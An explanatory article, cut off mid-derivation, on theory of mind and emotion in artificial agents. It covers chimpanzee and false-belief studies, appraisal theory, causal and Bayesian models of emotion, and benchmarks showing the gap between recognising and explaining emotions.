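# Theory of Mind in Artificial Agents: Causal Models and Lived Experience

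## What it means to model another mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, emotions and other mental states to others and use them to predict and explain behavior. The term comes from research on chimpanzees in the 1970s. Psychologists who study children soon adopted it, and artificial intelligence researchers followed, since a machine that works among people has to anticipate what they will do. Much of the work on machines and feelings concerns the narrower task of emotion recognition, which assigns an emotion label or score to a face, voice, body or piece of text. A system can do this accurately without representing why the person feels that way.

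Two people may look equally upset, one because she has just learned that a close friend betrayed her, and the other because he bet his savings on a long shot and lost. A program that labels both of them "sad" may be right both times, but the label isn't enough to work out what would help. "You did nothing wrong" could console the woman, but the man wouldn't believe it, and he may need help with his rent. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) gives a milder example, in which Tim is disappointed after a speech, either because he stuttered or because the audience asked hard questions. If the questions were the cause, a friend can suggest that hard questions are a sign of interest, but that wouldn't help if the cause was the stutter.

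### Chimpanzees, children and false beliefs

Premack and Woodruff (1978), two psychologists working with chimpanzees, introduced the term "theory of mind". They said an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because the inferred states can be used to predict behaviour. *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001) quotes Premack's later addition that the ape should also use these states to explain behaviour.

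Sarah, the fourteen-year-old chimpanzee in the study, watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying and failing to reach bananas that hung too high, lay too far outside the bars or sat behind a box. The trainer froze the tape, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room. Sarah chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which the man had to take heavy cement blocks off the box before he could move it.

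Premack and Woodruff considered several explanations for Sarah's choices. She might have been completing a familiar sequence by association. She might have thought that the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them, which would be theory of mind. Or she might have put herself in his place and picked what she would do, which they called empathy. To test the empathy explanation, they changed the actor. Sarah picked the good outcome in all eight trials with her favourite trainer, but in only two of eight with a man she showed no affection for. In the other six, she chose pictures such as the man falling over the box. If she were choosing what she would do herself, the actor should have made no difference. But the result doesn't establish that she was predicting anything either. As Premack and Woodruff suggested, she may have been choosing what she would like to see happen.

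Premack and Woodruff had even less evidence that the chimpanzee Sarah attributed knowledge or belief. In a test where the actors were a four-year-old girl and a grown woman, Sarah mostly picked the correct solution for both, and the tasks turned out to be easy enough for a four-year-old anyway. Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the research and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but no evidence yet that they understand false beliefs.

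The false-belief task asks a subject to predict the action of someone whose belief about the world is wrong. It uses a false belief because an observer can often predict what someone with a true belief will do from the facts alone, without considering her mind. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who goes by where the marble is will answer "the box". To answer correctly, as Leslie (2000) points out, the child has to take into account both Sally's desire for the marble and her outdated belief about where it is. Leslie (1994) puts the age at which children manage this at about four.

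The task requires predicting what Sally will do, but not how she will feel when she opens the basket. Predicting her feelings would require some account of emotion.

### From an event to an emotion

Researchers don't agree on what an emotion is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion, definitions are pulled between matching ordinary usage and being useful for building theories. Appraisal theories, a family of psychological accounts dating from the 1960s, offer a definition that is useful for building theories. In *Appraisal theories of emotion*, Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues describe an emotion as an episode in which several things change together: the person's evaluation of what is going on, their readiness to act, their bodily state, their expression and behaviour, and what it feels like to them.

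An appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event against their goals and expectations. The person judges whether the event was wanted, whether it was expected, whether they, somebody else or circumstances caused it, and whether they can do anything about it. Moors and colleagues give the example of a woman who is losing sleep, sees her neighbour as the cause, and does not know whether she can change the situation. They use the word "concerns" for what people weigh events against, which includes nearly everything a person cares about: needs, attachments, values, current goals and beliefs.

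Appraisal theories hold that the link from events to emotions varies from person to person, while the link from appraisals to emotions is stable. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) presents a test made of a thousand one-sentence scenes, each with two people who have opposite feelings about the same event. In one scene, a mother and daughter hear a door jam with a thump but believe different things about the noise. The daughter, inside the bedroom, knows the door will stay shut, and the annotators labelled her relieved. Her mother, in the hallway, thinks somebody is forcing the door, and they labelled her afraid.

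The woman and the gambler can now be told apart. Both events went against what the person wanted. She traces hers to someone she trusted, and he traces his to his own choice or to bad luck. Ong and colleagues draw the whole chain as a diagram, which in simplified form runs:

**event + beliefs + desires → appraisal → emotion → expression and action**

Each arrow means "brings about", so the diagram is a small causal model. It represents which variables bring about which others, and we can use it to work out what would happen if one of them were changed. Changing a variable from outside is called an intervention, written do(x), and it differs from merely observing the variable's value. For example, seeing someone smile raises the odds that they are happy, but if a photographer orders a whole room to smile, the smiles are no longer much evidence of who is happy. In symbols, P(happy | smile)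 is high, while P(happy | do(smile)) is about what P(happy) was before the order, because the arrow runs from emotion to expression and the order changes only the expression.

That is a simplification, because Moors and colleagues describe emotion as a loop in which changes in behaviour or the body feed back into appraisal, so a forced smile might affect the emotion after all. The diagram shows only one pass through the loop. It is also an observer's theory of how emotions work, and Ong and colleagues stress that such a theory may be wrong about emotions in general or about the person being observed. A colleague who thinks an employee has already heard about her glowing review will not expect it to surprise her.

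A causal model also supports counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. An example is whether the woman would be upset if her friend had kept quiet. An intervention can concern people in general, but this counterfactual is about her in particular and takes as given everything already known about her day. Computing an emotion from its causes is a separate problem that takes more mathematics than the diagram shows.

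### Theory or simulation

One account of how people understand other minds is theory-theory, which holds that we use a tacit theory of how mental states cause one another and cause behaviour. People use this theory without being able to recite it, as they do with grammar. A child facing the Sally question would apply something like "people look for a thing where they think it is". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* presents the view as a claim about folk psychology, our everyday way of making sense of what people do. Supporters disagree about where the theory comes from. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes one version in which children form hypotheses and check them against experience, as a scientist would, and another in which the structure is innate and matures with age.

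Simulation theory says that we understand other minds by running our own mental processes on the other person's situation. Here the child imagines having put the marble in the basket and having missed the switch, then uses her own decision-making to work out where she would look. She needs no stored rules about people, but she must keep her own knowledge of the box out of the simulation, or she will mispredict where Sally will look. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal set out the modern form of the view in two 1986 papers, both critical of theory-theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gordon finds the idea already in what David Hume and Adam Smith wrote about sympathy.

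The name "theory of mind" can be misleading here because it refers to the ability to model another mind, which simulation theorists also think people have. Premack and Woodruff's "empathy" was a simulation account before that label existed. They noted that it overlaps with theory of mind, since an animal that puts itself in an actor's place has already attributed a purpose to that actor.

### Three claims to keep apart

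Arguments about whether machines can understand feelings often run these together:

- Recognising an emotion differs from explaining it.
- Explaining an emotion takes a causal model of the person's mind.
- A causal model of minds has to come from lived experience.

The claim about recognition is the easiest to check, because researchers can score the two abilities separately and see whether they go together. *From Surface to Depth* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI models that take in video, sound and text. It scored whether the models named a person's emotion correctly and what they said about six aspects of the person's appraisal, such as who was responsible and whether the person could cope. VideoChat-Flash named the right emotion 55.36% of the time but scored only 2.69 out of 100 on the appraisals. GPT-5.2 named the right emotion less often, 46.33% of the time, but scored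 56.30 on the appraisals. Any aspect a model doesn't mention counts as zero, so VideoChat-Flash's low score may mostly reflect missing reasons rather than bad ones. The score also measures how close a model's words come in meaning to a reference answer that people had checked, which falls well short of testing whether the model can identify what would have changed the emotion. Still, the model that was better at naming emotions was worse on the appraisals, which is enough to support the claim about recognition.

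The scenes with two people suggest that labelling emotions is itself harder without surface cues. Bommana and colleagues kept emotion words and stock facial expressions out of their sentences, so a reader has to infer the emotion from the situation. They tested seven language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by now an older model, scored 67.3 out of 100, averaged over ten emotions. Two human annotators had agreed on 83.9% of the positive labels and 88.5% of the negative ones. The model's score and the annotators' agreement are different measures, so comparing them gives only a rough estimate of the gap. Part of the gap also comes from fine distinctions between emotions. GPT-5.5 found only about a fifth of the cases that the annotators called joy, and it mostly labelled the positive cases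 it missed as relief.

Explaining an emotion may require a causal model, since "she is sad because she lost her wallet" seems to imply that she would be less sad, or not sad at all, if she still had it. Ong and colleagues group explanation with counterfactual reasoning for this reason. In their notation, recognition is P(emotion | expression), a single step back from effect to cause, whereas an explanation has to identify the causes of the emotion and say what would follow without them. Still, explanation could differ from recognition in this way without requiring a causal model. A system could often give the right reason by storing a vast number of stories in which people say why they felt as they did, and reusing the reason from the most similar one. This is the same association account that was offered for Sarah's choices. It can be tested by changing one detail that matters, such as making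 the friend's betrayal an accident, and seeing whether the answer changes as it should.

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues define theory of mind as a causal model of mental states and behaviour, and they object that ordinary benchmarks don't test for one. Premack and Woodruff's looser definition requires inferences about mental states that support predictions, but doesn't specify what must produce those inferences. Under their definition, whether theory of mind requires a causal model is an empirical question.

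The claim about lived experience is stronger still, and it could be false even if explanation does require a causal model. A doctor can know what causes a disease, and what would relieve it, without having had it. The same can be true of emotions. Ong and colleagues wrote a probabilistic model of how people judge the feelings of someone who has just won or lost a gamble, and it predicted those judgments accurately even though the program had never won or lost anything. The people who chose its variables and supplied its data had plenty of experience of winning and losing, so the result shows only that a causal model, once built, can run in a system that has no lived experience. It is harder to say whether a system could arrive at such a model without relying on people who have had the experience.

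### What "lived experience" can mean

Lived experience covers states that the modeller has been in and learned from, rather than only observed or read about. People use the term in at least three senses. The first is having felt the state; on this view, a person understands betrayal by having been betrayed. The second is having acted and met the results, as when a child grabs a toy and finds out how the other child reacts. The third is having a body with needs, so that some events really are good or bad for the modeller.

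An agent can have needs without much experience of acting, or the reverse. A program that learns a game by playing it has acted and seen the results millions of times but has no body that needs anything, while a newborn has needs from the first hour and has done almost nothing. Moors and colleagues write that newborns can already appraise things as pleasant or unpleasant, but that an infant's general distress divides into sadness and anger only when the infant can perceive differences in who or what caused the trouble. If so, needs alone don't supply the distinction between the betrayed woman and the gambler.

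Needs are clearly connected to appraisal, which weighs events against a person's concerns. A system with no concerns of its own would have to represent someone else's without being able to compare them with its own. Simulation theory suggests this is a serious handicap, because a simulator uses its own responses to understand other people's. On theory-theory it may not matter much, provided the system can learn a theory of other minds without having concerns itself. Cuzzolin proposes a middle position, in which a machine with no evidence about another agent should use its own thinking process as a stand-in for that agent's, then keep updating the model from experience.

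Sarah's later tests show why it is important to specify which kind of experience is missing. Premack and Woodruff gave her a new set of problems: a man locked in a cage, a man shivering beside a dead heater, an unplugged phonograph, and a hose that was not attached to the tap. She chose the right photograph every time. When the choices were finer, such as a lit paper wick, an unlit one and a burnt-out one, she made one error in twelve, which they attributed to a photograph too small to show that a key was bent. She had often watched her trainers light the heater and wash the floor, but she had never done any of it herself. She therefore didn't need to have performed these particular acts to solve the problems, but she may still have needed an animal's body and her fourteen years of getting things she wanted.

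## What emotion recognition systems infer from a face, a voice or a text

Almost all emotion recognition systems learn from labelled examples. Developers gather thousands of photographs, clips or posts, pair each one with a label, and adjust the system until its output matches the labels as often as possible. What the system learns therefore depends on who chose the labels and what information they had.

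### From a recording to a label

In older two-stage systems, software analyzing a face first measured muscle movements, usually with the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each visible movement a number. Raising the inner corners of the eyebrows is action unit 1, and lowering them is action unit 4. The coding describes only the movement and does not establish whether it expresses an emotion, as Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues note in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). The best software agreed with expert human coders about 90% of the time on well-lit, front-facing, posed photographs. In a 2017 competition with less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83%.

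A classifier then turned these measurements into an emotion. Mukherjee (2025), in *Towards Context-sensitive Emotion Recognition*, describes the output as either a category such as "fear" or a position on continuous scales, such as how pleasant the state is and how aroused the person is. Systems for voices did much the same with pitch, loudness and rhythm, and systems for text with words.

Newer systems use a single neural network that learns for itself which features matter. A recent example is UEmo-D1, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *UEmo-D1*. They built it on a small multimodal model, meaning a language model that also takes in pictures, video and sound. The user supplies a clip, an instruction such as "identify the speaker's emotion", and a lettered list of options. The network converts the frames, the sound and the words into lists of numbers, combines them, and produces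 a raw score z for each letter. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

**P(option v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ exp(z_u / τ)**

The sum runs over the options on the list, so their probabilities add up to one. If the right emotion isn't on the list, the wrong ones still share the full probability. The temperature τ makes the probabilities more or less even without changing which option comes first. Wu and colleagues set it after training so that the network's confidence would match how often it was right. The two differed by 4.7 percentage points on average, so when UEmo-D1 gives "anger" a probability of 70%, the label is "anger" roughly 70% of the time.

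Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the labelled emotion. The network may learn to use the events in a clip if they help it predict the label, but training does not require it to represent what caused the emotion.

### Whose judgement the label records

In most emotion recognition datasets, onlookers supply the labels. MELD, a standard test, consists of lines from the sitcom *Friends*. Its annotators watched each scene and chose an emotion for each line, but the actors may not have felt those emotions. Mukherjee works with EMOTIC, a set of web photographs with 26 possible emotion labels, and acknowledges that because onlookers supplied the labels, the research can only be about perceived emotion, not felt emotion.

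Models now label some of the data used to train emotion recognition systems. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists who labelled each of the main training sets. A model labelled all 28,618 clips in one set. In another, with 115,595 clips, a model did most of the labelling with help from people. A system trained on such a set learns to reproduce another system's guesses about what emotions people would see.

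Asking people what they feel doesn't reliably establish which emotion they are in. Barrett and colleagues point out that people can be in an emotional state without being aware of it, and that some people have trouble putting what they feel into words. Bodily measurements don't settle the matter either. In anger, for example, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotions. Barrett and colleagues conclude that no objective measure yet distinguishes one emotion category from another in a way that replicates. What researchers call accuracy is therefore agreement between judges, who may include the person, the scientist and the annotators.

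This matters most when the annotators are wrong. Suppose the woman who was betrayed by her friend smiles through a meeting at work, and the annotators watching the recording label her "happy". A system that answers "sad" would be marked wrong even though its answer is correct.

### How well current systems match the labels

On 500 MELD clips with seven possible emotions, UEmo-D1 matched the annotators' label 68.8% of the time. Qwen3-Omni, the best of the other models Wu and colleagues tested, scored 55.4%, and Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 50.6%. Across 41 test sets, which also covered subjects such as sarcasm and the feelings a picture evokes in viewers, UEmo-D1 averaged 75.6% and Gemini-3.5-Flash, the runner-up, averaged 62.3%.

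Some of this lead probably comes from familiarity with the labels. Wu and colleagues had trained UEmo-D1 on about 19,000 other examples from MELD, so it could learn how MELD's annotators use words like "disgust". Another of their experiments shows how narrow this learning can be. The model they started from had an accuracy of 34.5% on faces, and training on the full data raised this to 66.8%. Training on everything except the facial expression data lowered it to 30.2%, although training only on voices raised it to 38.4% and training only on filmed conversations raised it to 37.4%.

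Producing more text before the answer didn't help much either. Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 51.8% when it answered in its usual way, with about 23 words, and 59.2% when it had to pick a letter immediately. Most of the other models also did better without the extra words, although some wrote hardly any to begin with. Wu and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning may help explain an answer more than it improves accuracy. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier result, in which the model that was better at naming emotions was worse at giving the appraisals behind them.

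Emotion recognition scores drop when the recording is poor. In *Face Is Not All You Need*, Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,000 clips and, in most of them, degraded the face or removed the sound or the picture. They tested seven multimodal models, mostly small or cheap ones. The best, Gemini-3.1-flash, reached an F1 score of 46.6 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.) Sound made up for much of what the face no longer showed. Removing the sound from clips with a blurred face lowered Qwen3.5-27b's score from 46.8 to 30.8.

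Jia and colleagues also had the models describe the face, body, scene and sound before naming an emotion. A judge model marked these descriptions out of ten, and separately marked the step from the description to the person's feelings. All seven models scored higher on the description. Qwen3.5-plus, for example, got 6.70 for describing and 5.32 for inferring. Qwen3.5-plus was also the judge, so it marked its own answers, although its marks were close to those of three human experts on a sample of 173. The two marks also follow different criteria, so a gap of about a point may be partly due to a stricter second scale.

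### What a face gives away

Better recordings and larger networks would help only as far as expressions carry information about emotion. Mukherjee gives the example of crying, which can go with sadness, joy, relief or frustration. The same tears and contorted face can mean different things at a funeral and a wedding. One emotion can also produce different expressions, as when an angry person scowls, cries, goes quiet or smiles politely.

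Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on whether anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise can each be diagnosed from a facial expression, as many people assume. They judged the evidence by three criteria. An expression is reliable if people usually make it when they have the emotion, specific if they seldom make it otherwise, and generalisable if both hold across situations, people and cultures.

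A meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols combined 47 studies with 3,599 participants to measure how reliably emotions produce the expected facial expressions. On average, the expected face appeared in 19% of emotional episodes, ranging from 15% to 25% across emotions. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.32. These results are better than chance, but people in these studies usually did something else with their faces. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, where the emotions may have been mild, so stronger feelings might produce the expected faces more often.

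A recognition system needs specificity most, because it infers the emotion from the face. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is angry 5% of the time, scowls in 20% of their angry moments and scowls in 5% of their other moments, perhaps because they are concentrating or have the sun in their eyes. Out of 2,000 moments, they are angry in 100 and scowl in 20 of those. They also scowl in 95 of the other 1,900. So only 20 of the 115 scowls, about 17%, occur when the person is angry, even though they are four times as likely to scowl when angry. Barrett and colleagues note that most studies don't report how often a facial movement occurs when the emotion is absent, so the meta-analysis couldn't give an overall estimate of specificity.

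Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes a later test of the same idea, in which researchers used machine learning to analyse the faces of famous actors portraying emotions. The actors portrayed the same emotion with many different facial expressions, and similar expressions didn't reliably go with the same emotion. If scowling were the expression of anger, the actors should have scowled when portraying anger and at no other time.

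Other researchers find considerably more order in facial expressions. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier studies relied on few people and a few stereotypical pictures. The group includes the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen, and some of its members work at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion recognition. The researchers had 5,833 people in six countries imitate the expressions in 4,659 natural photographs, which produced 423,193 new pictures. The participants also rated each expression, in their own language, for 48 emotions and mental states. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict these ratings from facial movements, without using the person's appearance or the context. They found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning, far more than the six emotions in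 Barrett's review.

This is good evidence that people read many different meanings into faces, and that these meanings correspond to facial movements closely enough for a network to learn them. It doesn't directly show how often people who feel something make the corresponding face, because the participants were copying photographs. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to measuring this. It covers 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

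The two sides disagree less than it may appear. Barrett and colleagues accept that faces and emotions go together more often than chance would predict, and with tens of thousands of videos even a loose connection shows up clearly in the averages. But an employer can't use a loose connection to tell what a particular employee is feeling on a given afternoon. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its recitals cite doubts about the scientific basis of such systems, because expressions vary across cultures, across situations and within one person, and because the systems are limited in reliability, specificity and generalisability.

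### A map of emotions without labels

Many of the problems above come from making people or machines choose from a list of emotion words. In *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion*, Du, Lu and colleagues used a method that doesn't need a list. They were concerned that a model that has to name an emotion may just repeat labels from its training. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper on 4 December 2026, according to the Chinese news report *硅基生命？* (赵, 2026).

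They took 2,180 short videos that evoke emotions in viewers. One model watched the videos, while another, which handles only text, read descriptions of them. In each trial the model got three videos or descriptions and had to pick the one whose emotional effect differed most from the other two. Du and colleagues collected over 12 million of these choices. They then looked for a set of 30 numbers for each video that would predict them. If x_i stands for the numbers belonging to video i, the probability that videos i and j stay together and k is the odd one out is

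**exp(x_i · x_j) / [exp(x_i · x_j) + exp(x_i · x_k) + exp(x_j · x_k)]**

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers of two videos and adding up the results, so videos that score high on the same numbers count as similar. No number can be negative, and the fitting method pushes as many as possible towards zero, which makes the rest easier to interpret. Each of the 30 numbers is a dimension of the resulting "emotion space".

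Many of the dimensions matched emotions that people have words for. In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the paper, both models had a dimension for adoration, which was high for cute animals, and another for triumph. Other dimensions mixed an emotion category with a general quality such as pleasantness. The videos formed clusters with gradual transitions between them, for instance from amusing clips to frightening ones.

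Du and colleagues also compared the space with brain activity, using existing scans of five people who had watched the same videos. For each small region of the brain, they measured how similar the responses to each pair of videos were, then checked whether pairs that were similar in the brain were also similar in the model's space. In the temporoparietal junction, an area involved in thinking about other people, the space from the model that watched the videos matched brain activity at least as well as people's own emotion ratings did. The 2025 version had a stronger claim in its title, "more accurately than human self-reports". Five people is a small sample, though the pattern was similar in all of them. 赵 reports that the match remained after the researchers removed the effects of visual content, motion and general meaning.

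The space wasn't entirely free of human labels. In the 2025 version, the models had instructions to act as experts on emotion and describe their emotional response to each clip before choosing. Both models had also learned from huge amounts of text in which people name and compare their feelings. Still, the experiment shows that a model can organise emotional material in much the way people do, with similar material close together and fine gradations between.

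A car crash and a scene from a horror film can be near each other in this space because both frighten people, but we can't infer from their closeness what causes the fear or what would reduce it. A viewer who learns that the crash was a stunt may stop being afraid, although the footage is the same. The space can't represent this change because it gives each clip a single position, regardless of what a particular viewer believes.

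Du and colleagues made another kind of change, raising or lowering a single dimension and having a video generator redraw the clip to match. When they raised a dimension connected with fear, a peaceful campfire became a vehicle leaping through flames. This shows which sights go with which emotions, and that someone could use the dimensions to control a video generator. In the 2025 version, however, they checked the edited clips by showing them to the multimodal model, and left for future work whether the edits would change people's brain activity.

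### How people work back from a face to an event

People see the same ambiguous faces, and they often also know something about the situation. Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, used the British game show *Golden Balls* to study how people combine the two. At the end of each episode, two players secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot, which averaged about $25,600 in the games studied. If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that player takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything.

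The researchers cut 88 silent five-second clips, each showing one player as the choices were revealed, with 22 clips for each of the four outcomes. They explained the rules to 93 people and asked them to guess from each clip what both players had done. Unlike most emotion tests, this one has correct answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The guesses were correct 36.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, and no one got more than 53% right.

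People guessed correctly 54.1% of the time when both players had split the money, but only 15.9% of the time, well below chance, when both had stolen and got nothing. They mostly thought that these pairs had split the money, and they did even worse on these clips when they were most confident. If people were simply having trouble making out the expressions, their wrong answers should have been more scattered.

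Houlihan and colleagues thought that people were comparing two things: the emotion they saw in the player's face, and the emotions they would expect a player to have after each outcome. To test this, they measured both in new groups of people. One group of 164 read what had happened in a game, without seeing the player's reaction, and predicted how strongly the player would feel each of 20 emotions. Another group of 135 watched the clips without knowing the outcome and rated the same 20 emotions. The model combines them using Bayes' rule:

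**P(outcome | emotions seen) ∝ P(outcome) × P(emotions seen | outcome)**

The last term is high if the emotions seen in the clip are close to the emotions people predicted for that outcome. P(outcome) is how likely people think each outcome is to begin with, which the researchers estimated from guesses about how others would answer. The model does this calculation for each person who rated the clip and averages the results. If a player who has failed to steal the jackpot looks pleased, the ratings will resemble the predictions for a player who has shared it, and the model will make the same mistake people made.

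The model's guesses correlated with people's at r = 0.88 across all clips and outcomes, and it was right 33.9% of the time, about as often as people were. The researchers also built a "recognition" version, which replaced the predicted emotions with those people saw in players who actually got each outcome. It represents an observer who knows how winners and losers look and matches the face to the right pattern. Its guesses correlated with people's at only r = 0.71, even though the researchers had tuned it to fit as well as possible and had not tuned the first model at all.

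So people's guesses depend on what they expect others to feel, even when those expectations don't fit the faces. The experiment gives weaker evidence about how people form these expectations. The recognition version assumes that people know accurately how players look, so its failure doesn't rule out that people match faces to patterns but have learned the wrong ones, perhaps from films. The experiment also covers only one unusual situation, in which players knew they were on television and may have hidden their feelings.

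A machine that worked this way would need its own predictions of how a player would feel after each outcome. Houlihan and colleagues got their predictions by asking 164 people, so their model explains how someone could use such predictions, but not how to calculate them from what a player wanted and believed.

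## How a causal model explains why a person feels as they do

To predict how someone will feel, an observer has to know what happened and what the person wanted and expected. In a lottery, the wants and expectations are easy to infer, because almost every player wants to win more money and anyone can work out the odds. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) used a lottery in *Affective cognition* to find out which facts about a gamble people rely on when they predict a player's emotions.

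### Predicting how a lottery player feels

A hundred people watched a stick figure spin a wheel with three prizes, such as $25, $60 and $100. The sectors differed in size, so some prizes were visibly more likely than others. After the wheel stopped, the participants rated on nine-point scales how happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted, content and disappointed the figure felt.

Ong and colleagues tried seven features of the gamble as predictors, including how close the pointer had come to another prize and how much more the player could have won. Only three of them predicted most of the emotions: the amount won, the prediction error and the absolute size of the prediction error. The prediction error (PE) is the amount won minus the wheel's expected value, which is the average prize with each prize counted in proportion to its chance. With amounts in dollars, the formula for happiness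 is

**happiness = 4.515 + 0.0386 × win + 0.0350 × PE − 0.0177 × |PE|**

The formulas for the other seven emotions have the same form with different numbers.

If a man wins $60 and the wheel's expected value was also $60, the formula gives a happiness of 6.8. With an expected value of $40, the same prize gives 7.2, and with $80, only 5.8. Falling $20 short therefore lowers his happiness about three times as much as an unexpected $20 raises it. This is because the two PE terms partly cancel when he wins more than expected (0.0350 − 0.0177 = 0.0173 points per dollar) and add up when he wins less (0.0527 points per dollar). Economists call this asymmetry loss aversion and had long known it from how people value their own gains and losses, but here the participants expected it of a stick figure.

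How much each factor matters differs between emotions. Disappointment depends more on the prediction error than on the amount won, and anger hardly depends on the amount won at all. Surprise fits the pattern less well because it also depends on how unlikely the prize was and on what else the player could have won. When Ong and colleagues pooled data from 690 participants, they found that near misses also had a small effect. When a player won $60, having the pointer stop just short of the $100 sector lowered predicted happiness by about as much as losing $2.

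Because these formulas go from causes to effects, Bayes' rule makes it possible to use them in the other direction. Another 122 people saw a player's emotions but not where the wheel had stopped, and judged how likely each prize was. The formulas and the sizes of the sectors together predicted their answers with a correlation of 0.81. Ong and colleagues also combined an outcome with a facial expression:

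**P(emotion | outcome, face) ∝ P(emotion | outcome) × P(emotion | face) / P(emotion)**

Both terms in the numerator already include how common the emotion is in general, so dividing by P(emotion) avoids counting that twice. A clue that strongly suggests one emotion affects the result more than a vague one. With computer-generated faces, the predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.81, compared with 0.73 using the face alone and 0.69 using the outcome alone.

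The rule did less well with words. Participants who knew only that a player had said "dang" put his happiness at about 2.7, and those who knew only that he had won a large prize put it at about 8.2. Those who knew both put it at 8.75. Ong and colleagues suspect that participants heard "dang" as sarcasm or exaggeration. If so, participants used the outcome to interpret the word, whereas the rule treats the two as separate clues.

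A lottery leaves out most of what people have feelings about, because the players make no choices and nobody else is involved. Ong and colleagues could assume what the players wanted, but they acknowledge that in most situations an observer would have to infer it. Their model also predicts the same emotions for everybody who gets the same outcome from the same wheel. It could partly explain the feelings of the gambler who lost his savings, but it has no variable for another person, so it can't represent the woman whose friend betrayed her.

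### Why the appraisals have to be computed

*Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind* (Saxe and Houlihan, 2017) gives the example of a friend who feels smug about being up early. Her face and posture show that she is calm and pleased. To see that she is smug, an observer has to know that she chose to get up, rather than being woken by a screaming baby, and that she put the extra hours to good use. These facts concern how she appraises the morning.

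Researchers have often asked people to supply the appraisals. Saxe and Houlihan describe a program that used human ratings of 25 appraisals to pick the right emotion out of 14 for 51% of 6,000 real-life events. Another program used ratings of 38 appraisals and picked the right emotion out of 20 for 57% of 200 short stories, while people who read the stories were right for 63%. A program given the appraisals can therefore often identify the emotion, but the people who rated them had already done the hard part of working out what each event meant to the person in it.

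Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, built a model that calculates the appraisals itself. It predicts players' emotions in Split or Steal, the round of *Golden Balls* in which two players, called Arthur and Bella in the paper, secretly choose whether to share the jackpot or try to take all of it. From Arthur's choice, the model infers what he wanted and what he believed about Bella. It then calculates how he would appraise the outcome given those wants and beliefs, and converts the appraisals into predictions of 20 emotions.

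### Working back from a choice to its motives

Arthur's motives can be inferred by inverse planning, which means working back from an action to the beliefs and desires behind it by assuming that the person chose it more or less rationally. People also reason this way about emotional reactions. In an experiment that Saxe and Houlihan describe, Grace adds a white powder to a girl's coffee. The powder is poison, and the girl drinks the coffee and dies. Participants who saw Grace smile concluded that she had known about the poison and had wanted the girl to die.

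Inverse planning starts with a forward model of how a player with given desires and beliefs would choose. Houlihan and colleagues began with an anonymous version of the game, without an audience. They took their account of what players care about from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes in two ways. They dislike ending up with less than others, and usually to a different degree they dislike ending up with more than their fair share. Arthur's expected utility for a choice a, meaning how good he expects its result to be, is

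**EU(a) = Σ_b q(b) × [w_money · v(Money − m₀) − w_ahead · v(Ahead) − w_behind · v(Behind)]**

The sum runs over Bella's two possible choices b, and q(b) is the probability Arthur gives each. Money is what he would win, Ahead is how much more he would get than Bella, and Behind is how much less. The three weights w, each between 0 and 1, represent how much he cares about these. The reference point m₀, around $1,000 in the simulations, is what he expected to win before he knew the size of the jackpot, so a smaller win feels like a loss.

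The function v(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + |x|) makes each extra dollar count for less than the one before. With a jackpot of $100,000, winning all of it instead of half raises v by only about 0.7, while being $100,000 ahead of Bella gives a v of about 11.5. Arthur will therefore prefer to split even if he only mildly dislikes taking more than his share, provided he trusts Bella to split as well.

Even a sensible player doesn't always pick the better option. The softmax rule allows for this by turning expected utilities into probabilities:

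**P(a | w, q) = exp(λ · EU(a)) / [exp(λ · EU(split)) + exp(λ · EU(steal))]**

If λ were zero, Arthur would choose between the two options at random. The larger λ is, the more reliably he picks the option with the higher expected utility. Houlihan and colleagues set λ to 2.

Suppose Arthur's weight for money is 1 and his other two weights are 0.5. If he gives Bella a 70% chance of splitting, these formulas make him split with a probability of 97%. If he gives her a 50% chance, this drops to 33%, and if he gives her a 30% chance, to less than 1%. His choice is therefore good evidence of what he believed about her. To work back from the choice, the model uses Bayes' rule:

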